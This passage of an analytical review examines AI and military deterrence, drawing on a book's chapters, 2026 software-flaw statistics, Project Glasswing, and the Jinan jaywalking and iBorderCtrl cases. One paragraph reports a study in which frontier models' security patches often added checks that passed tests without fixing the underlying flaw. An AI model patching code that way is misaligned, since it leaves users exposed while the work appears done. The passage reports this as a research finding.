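States also differ in what they will let AI do. When Wilner and Babb wrote, the United States and several European allies openly opposed letting machines kill without human intervention, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he was "dead against" it. Wilner and Babb thought that China, Russia and Israel might be more willing. They warn that alliance members that use less AI may slow joint operations, and that allies that disagree about ethics may refuse to share training data or intelligence produced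 by AI.

A state might also gain by announcing looser ethical limits on its weapons. If state B says that its weapons will choose their own targets, state A may fear an attack that B cannot call off. Wilner and Babb suggest that A might then hide its own ethical limits so that B could not exploit them. Both tactics are hard to make credible, as are other claims about software, because an armed drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves its targets. B could be bluffing, and A's silence might not convince B that A has no limits.

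Companies' staff may also impose limits. An expert whom Wilner and Babb interviewed in January 2019 estimated that fewer than ten thousand people worldwide determined the next generation of AI. If enough of them in Western countries refused military work, China might gain an advantage because its companies have less freedom to refuse. The figure and much of the argument come from anonymous interviews at two Washington think tanks, so they are better evidence of what experts feared in 2019 than of how the workforce would behave.

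### Software flaws in 2026

Wilner and Babb had little evidence on whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Software security now offers some, because finding a flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker break in.

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck said researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). Attackers exploited about 1.4% of flaws, a share VulnCheck described as stable.

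A stable share is less reassuring than it sounds. If it applied equally to both totals, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. Other counts show smaller increases:

- Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
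- Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported. That is an increase of about two-thirds per month.

The counts differ because the organisations use different lists, and they include only attacks that somebody has noticed. They also cannot isolate the effect of AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, published flaws have increased partly because more organisations are now allowed to register them, so it does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study software fixes and work out how to break into systems that haven't installed them.

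One case shows how helping defenders can also help attackers. An autonomous AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group was exploiting it, and five more had joined within a week. Most exploitation begins soon after a flaw becomes public, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

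Defenders are much slower. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they detected from the US government's list of exploited ones (Sultan 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Finding flaws helps deterrence by denial only if somebody then repairs them. The delay also weakens the idea that revealing a cyber capability destroys it, since many systems stay vulnerable after the warning. A government that received a direct threat would presumably repair its own systems faster.

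Project Glasswing has a backlog in both reviewing and fixing software flaws. In early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000.

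AI could also write the repairs, but in one study its repairs were often poor. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex flaws under varying conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. The sample was small and included only difficult flaws, and newer models may do better.

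So far, AI seems to have sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, which gives attackers an opening even if they use no AI themselves. The opening may be temporary, as Cisco's researchers expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. But OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations warned in an August open letter that current defences would not hold for much longer against AI-driven attacks (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt*). Some signatories sell both AI and security products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning as well as expertise.

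Glasswing has also become a test of how well outsiders can judge an AI capability that its owner wants to show. Anthropic reported 37,966 findings in total but had published details of only 7,349. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity called the small number of fixes a "staggering failure". He also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were genuine, because the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports. KIberblick considers his criticism partly justified and partly a misreading, and notes that the public ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own software. These analysts disagreed about how capable the system was even though they had the ledger and the maintainers' replies, and a government trying to judge a rival's secret military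 AI would have much less evidence.

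## What the editors conclude, and on what evidence

In their final chapter, Osinga and Sweijs summarise the rest of the book and ask whether a fifth wave of deterrence research exists. They give AI less than a page and leave out the difficulty of showing a rival how good one's software is.

The editors spend most of that page summarizing what Wilner and Babb write about speed and inadvertent escalation. They expect AI to affect deterrence significantly, and they warn that an "illusion of certainty and superiority" may tempt leaders to take risks.

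The editors attribute the warning about overconfidence to Wilner and Babb, but it seems to be largely the editors' own. Wilner and Babb worry mostly about what a rival will believe about a state's AI, whereas the editors worry about what the state itself will believe. The editors also add that AI might remove human reasoning, as well as emotion, from coercion. Removing reasoning would be a much bigger change than removing emotion, because a leader who gets unemotional advice still has to decide what to do with it. This addition has some basis in Wilner and Babb's worry about leaders who rely on software in a crisis.

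Another addition is a "fail-safe automatic response option during escalation", which the editors do not explain. Presumably it would retaliate even if an attacker killed the defender's leaders or cut their communications. But engineers normally call a machine fail-safe if it does nothing dangerous when something goes wrong, and a weapon that fires back by itself is closer to the opposite. If a false alarm set it off, it would cause the inadvertent escalation that the editors warn about in their next paragraph.

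The most serious change is that Osinga and Sweijs leave out AI's signalling problem. Later in the same chapter, they say a key issue is whether deterrent signals were "both sent and understood". Phillip Pattee of the US Army Command and General Staff College, who reviewed *NL ARMS Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies 2020* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, advises readers who know the theory to start with the conclusion, but they would not learn about this problem there.

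### What cross-domain deterrence can offer

Sweijs discusses signalling at length in Chapter 8, the review of cross-domain deterrence he wrote with Samuel Zilincik. Only one sentence there concerns AI, and it cites an article by James Johnson for the view that semi-autonomous systems, and later AI-enhanced weapons, may be particularly destabilising. But the practical problems the chapter covers all arise with AI too.

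One is attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack. Collecting enough evidence about a cyberattack can take months, and by then a response may no longer deter anyone. Some scholars are more hopeful and think analysts can identify the attacker in most cases by comparing digital traces, location, methods and political motives. Autonomous weapons would make motives a less reliable clue. If B's drone destroys a fuel depot because its software mistook the depot for a radar, A may know the drone was B's but not whether B meant to attack.

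Threats are also more believable when the response fits the offence, but governments have no agreed way to compare violent acts with non-violent ones. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US drone, and President Trump refused to authorise air strikes in return. Zilincik and Isabelle Duyvesteyn report in Chapter 24 that Freedman thought this restraint emboldened Iran. Air strikes would probably have killed people in response to the loss of a machine. States that rely more on uncrewed weapons will face this choice more often. Some scholars suggest matching the effects of the attack, for instance by jamming a radar after an enemy has sabotaged a similar one. By the same logic, a state could destroy a drone after losing one.

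The most useful material for AI is about secrecy. Sweijs and Zilincik list several proposals for states whose cyber weapons depend on it:

- keep a large stock of them and use some as demonstrations, since they lose their value anyway as targets repair their flaws;
- advertise the ability to identify attackers instead of the ability to strike;
- threaten something visible, such as conventional force or sanctions, which still works after the rival has seen it.

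Sacrificing older tools might suit AI well if systems continue to go out of date quickly. A state could demonstrate last year's model to show its rival the minimum capability it faces. Advertising an ability to attribute attacks would be harder, because a claim to have good detection software is as open to doubt as any other claim about software. Visible threats avoid those doubts, but they deter through conventional forces or sanctions rather than through AI.

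The advice conflicts most on escalation. Some experts recommend restraint and others an early show of resolve, and Sweijs and Zilincik leave the question to future research. They also cite evidence that people react to the means of attack as well as to the damage, so a cyberattack may provoke less anger than a bombing that destroys the same things. It is unclear how people would react to an attack by autonomous weapons, which might seem less deliberate or more frightening.

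### Deterring a leader who has a machine adviser

Zilincik and Duyvesteyn reject early theorists' assumption that threats cause fear and that fear causes restraint. They argue that emotions depend on how a person interprets a situation, so a threat that frightens one leader may anger another. They use psychological research to compare three emotions.

| Emotion | When it arises | Typical effect on judgement |
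|---|---|---|
| Fear | Something threatens a person's goals | Feels uncertain and not in control; avoids risk |
| Anger | Somebody blocks the goals | Feels certain and in control; accepts risk |
| Happiness | The person reaches the goals | Feels certain and in control; accepts risk |

Osinga and Sweijs summarise this research without connecting it to AI, but it suggests how their "illusion of certainty" might work. Suppose A threatens to bomb B's refinery, and B's software estimates a 90% chance that A is bluffing. The forecast may give B's leader the feelings of certainty and control that a frightened person lacks. The leader might then risk defying A, even though the threatened damage has not changed. This is conjecture, since the research links certainty with anger and happiness but does not show that a confident forecast makes leaders bold. A forecast that A was sure to strike could make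 the leader more afraid.

To deter this leader, A would have to influence both the software's forecast and the leader's reaction to it. A stern speech might worry the leader but barely change the forecast, while a quiet movement of aircraft might do the reverse. A cannot see how B's software weighs speeches or aircraft movements. If B's leaders followed the software, A's threat could work only by changing the software's output, and the designers would have set how much the loss of the refinery counted.

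Emotions can also make the defender's threats more credible. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn cite research suggesting that attackers hold back partly because they expect their victims to enjoy taking revenge. If the defender handed retaliation over to software, the attacker's belief in the threat would have to rest on a program it could not inspect rather than on human anger, which it understands.

Zilincik and Duyvesteyn's own case study is weak evidence for any of this. It concerns the US drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasim Suleimani on 3 January 2020, which the US government justified as deterrence. They inferred each side's emotions from press and expert commentary and from events that would normally provoke such emotions. Iran replied with an attack on US positions in Iraq that killed nobody. Zilincik and Duyvesteyn take this restraint as a sign of fear, but a government calmly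 weighing the consequences might have done the same.

### The jaywalkers of Jinan

Wilner and Babb offer two cases from outside military affairs as early evidence on AI and deterrence. The first is a 90% fall in jaywalking, which they report for the city of Jinan. Their source, Han's *AI Photographs Chinese Jaywalkers; Shames Them on Public Screens* (2018), quotes a traffic police officer, Li Yong, who said that cases had fallen from 200 to 20 a day at one junction, so the figure does not describe the whole city.

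The remark was also ten months old by then. Xinhua's *Facial recognition installed at Chinese crossroads to tackle jaywalking* (2017) carried it on 20 June, about six weeks after the cameras went up. A day earlier, Global Voices' *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software* (2017) had attributed the claim of a 90% reduction to Li. So the evidence is one official's account of a few weeks at one junction, and he worked for the police force using the cameras. Neither Xinhua nor Han reports how the police counted jaywalkers before the cameras went up, or whether people started crossing illegally further down the road.

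It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from AI. The software matched faces to a police database, but Xinhua reports that an officer checked each match before the offender's details went up on a screen. The police then contacted the offenders, who could choose between a fine of 20 yuan (about $3), a half-hour course and 20 minutes helping to control traffic. An officer standing at the junction all day might have reduced jaywalking about as much.

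Even a carefully measured fall in jaywalking would reveal little about deterrence between rival states. People had been jaywalking 200 times a day, so the police could see a change within weeks, and they could call 20 a day a success. But two states may go decades without a war, and a single war means that deterrence has failed. Pedestrians also have no software to use against the cameras and cannot retaliate against the police.

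The case is more relevant to frequent, minor hostile acts, such as smuggling or small cyber intrusions. Sweijs and Zilincik describe cumulative deterrence, an approach based on Israel's experience, in which a defender accepts that some attacks will happen and tries to reduce them over time. Facial recognition might help if offenders expect the authorities to identify them.

### A lie detector for travellers

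The second case is iBorderCtrl, a research project that received €4.5 million from the EU and ended in August 2019. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions by webcam before their journey, while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly reveal lies. Human border guards would then receive a risk score. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, lists faster crossings and more secure checks as the main aims. Greek, Hungarian and Latvian border officers tested the system and helped to evaluate it. The summary mentions "promising results" for parts of the system, but no measurement of whether it discouraged anyone from crossing illegally.

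Wilner's team used the project as a case study. Between January and March 2020 they interviewed experts at organisations including the EU border agency Frontex, the British intelligence agency GCHQ and the security firm Darktrace. Wilner and Babb report five lessons:

1. AI deters as part of a longer process and not by itself.
2. Defenders must balance showing their capabilities against protecting them.
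3. Offenders may go elsewhere or adapt, so an apparent success may not be one.
4. To measure success, researchers must work out what would have happened without the AI.
5. Ethics will strongly affect how governments use AI and how they justify it.

A later article, *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021), reports the view of Dave Palmer, formerly of GCHQ and the British security service MI5, that AI is unlikely to deter criminals "on the spot" at a border. Wilner and colleagues think it more likely to help by identifying unlawful behaviour and passing the information to other agencies. When the EU used AI to intercept people smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers sent out misleading mobile phone data to confuse it. Wilner and colleagues point out that such adaptation is partly a success, because it burdens the smugglers, and partly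 a failure, because it makes them more sophisticated.

These lessons are plausible, but they rest mainly on the judgement of officials and other specialists. Wilner and Babb's list of organisations includes no one whom the EU was trying to deter. Neither Jinan nor iBorderCtrl counts as a demonstrated success by the standard of the fourth lesson, because nobody established what would have happened without the technology.

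It is not even clear that the software could detect lies. *iBorderCtrl*, by Patrick Breyer, a German politician who sued for the project's documents, reports that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted the project had not evaluated the error rate, or whether the software made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* quotes the researchers Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, who found that published tests of the underlying system had used fewer than 40 people, most of them white Europeans.

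The missing error rate matters because deterrence depends on the difference between how the system treats liars and how it treats honest travellers. Let *L* be the probability that the software flags a liar, *T* the probability that it flags an honest traveller, and *c* the cost to the traveller of being flagged. Then:

extra expected cost of lying = (*L* − *T*) × *c*

If the software flags 80% of liars and 30% of honest travellers, lying adds half of *c* to a traveller's expected loss. If it flags 50% of each group, lying adds nothing, however unpleasant the search is. This is Schelling's point that pain deters only if it depends on the other side's behaviour. A useless lie detector could still deter people who believed in it, but public doubts about the technology would make that less likely.

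The project did not lead directly to a working border system. According to AlgorithmWatch, the European Commission said in 2021 that it had never expected a ready-made product, although the aim stated in a project document was to eventually put real products on the market. Later EU projects drew on the work, including TRESSPASS, which also tried to detect insincerity in interviews. In 2021, EU judges gave Breyer access to some of the documents but ruled that commercial interests outweighed the public's interest in the rest. He lost his appeal in 2023, as Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics* also reported. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the detailed results of the pilot tests.

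### The fifth wave and its critics

Osinga and Sweijs conclude that a fifth wave of deterrence research is emerging but is still at an early stage. They base this on the range of actors, methods and domains in the book, and on how quickly ideas now pass between theory and practice. The range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the editors put the collection together. The exchange between theory and practice had also hardly begun for AI by 2020, when there was little practice to learn from.

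The editors openly acknowledge the weaknesses of this research. Scholars rarely specify whether a threat is supposed to influence one leader, a group of advisers or a whole state, and few studies trace how the people on either side made their decisions. The same criticism applies to Wilner and Babb, who write mostly of "challengers" and "defenders".

The editors also complain that researchers have made deterrence harder to test by stretching it to include compellence and persuasion. Sweijs's own chapter with Zilincik shows how difficult this stretching is to avoid. They propose "dissuasion" as an umbrella term for threats and rewards. This might allow "deterrence" to keep a narrower meaning, but it would be even harder to establish whether dissuasion had worked.

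Finally, Osinga and Sweijs warn that theory could become "not only hollow but also meaningless" if strategists lose touch with technical experts. They mention cyber and space here but not AI, where the danger is probably at least as great. They recommend detailed case studies first, then comparisons between cases, and perhaps larger samples later. They add that academics have little career incentive to do the cross-disciplinary work this would take. For military AI, secrecy would be a further obstacle.

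Reviewers had little to say about AI. In his review for *NATO Review*, which HCSS republished, Michael Rühle mentions it only in a list of topics. He calls Sweijs and Zilincik's chapter the centrepiece of the book but objects that they give no sign that their refined concepts "actually work". He argues that listing the many ways a state could dissuade an adversary is not the same as deterring it, and that determined aggressors have proved fairly immune to such measures. His objection also applies to the proposals for signalling with cyber weapons, which have not been tested for AI.

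Pattee is much more favourable and finds no weak chapters. He says that practice precedes theory in this book, which is true of peacekeeping and counterterrorism but not of AI. Jan-Leendert Voetelink, a retired Dutch lieutenant colonel writing in Militaire Spectator (2021), notes the growing risks from automated assessments, automated decisions and autonomous weapons. He also says the book is not a debate, and asks what happened to conflicting findings. On AI, Lindelauf's chapter does conflict with Wilner and Babb's over tracking nuclear launchers, but the editors summarise both without mentioning the disagreement.

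Wilner and Babb's chapter lists signalling last among five dangers, but Wilner and colleagues later put it first in a 2021 article. One of their interviewees, Joe Burton of the New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science, said that nuclear deterrence worked because "we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". Wilner and colleagues call for research into an AI equivalent of an open weapons test, which would demonstrate a capability without undermining it, but do not describe what such a test would involve.
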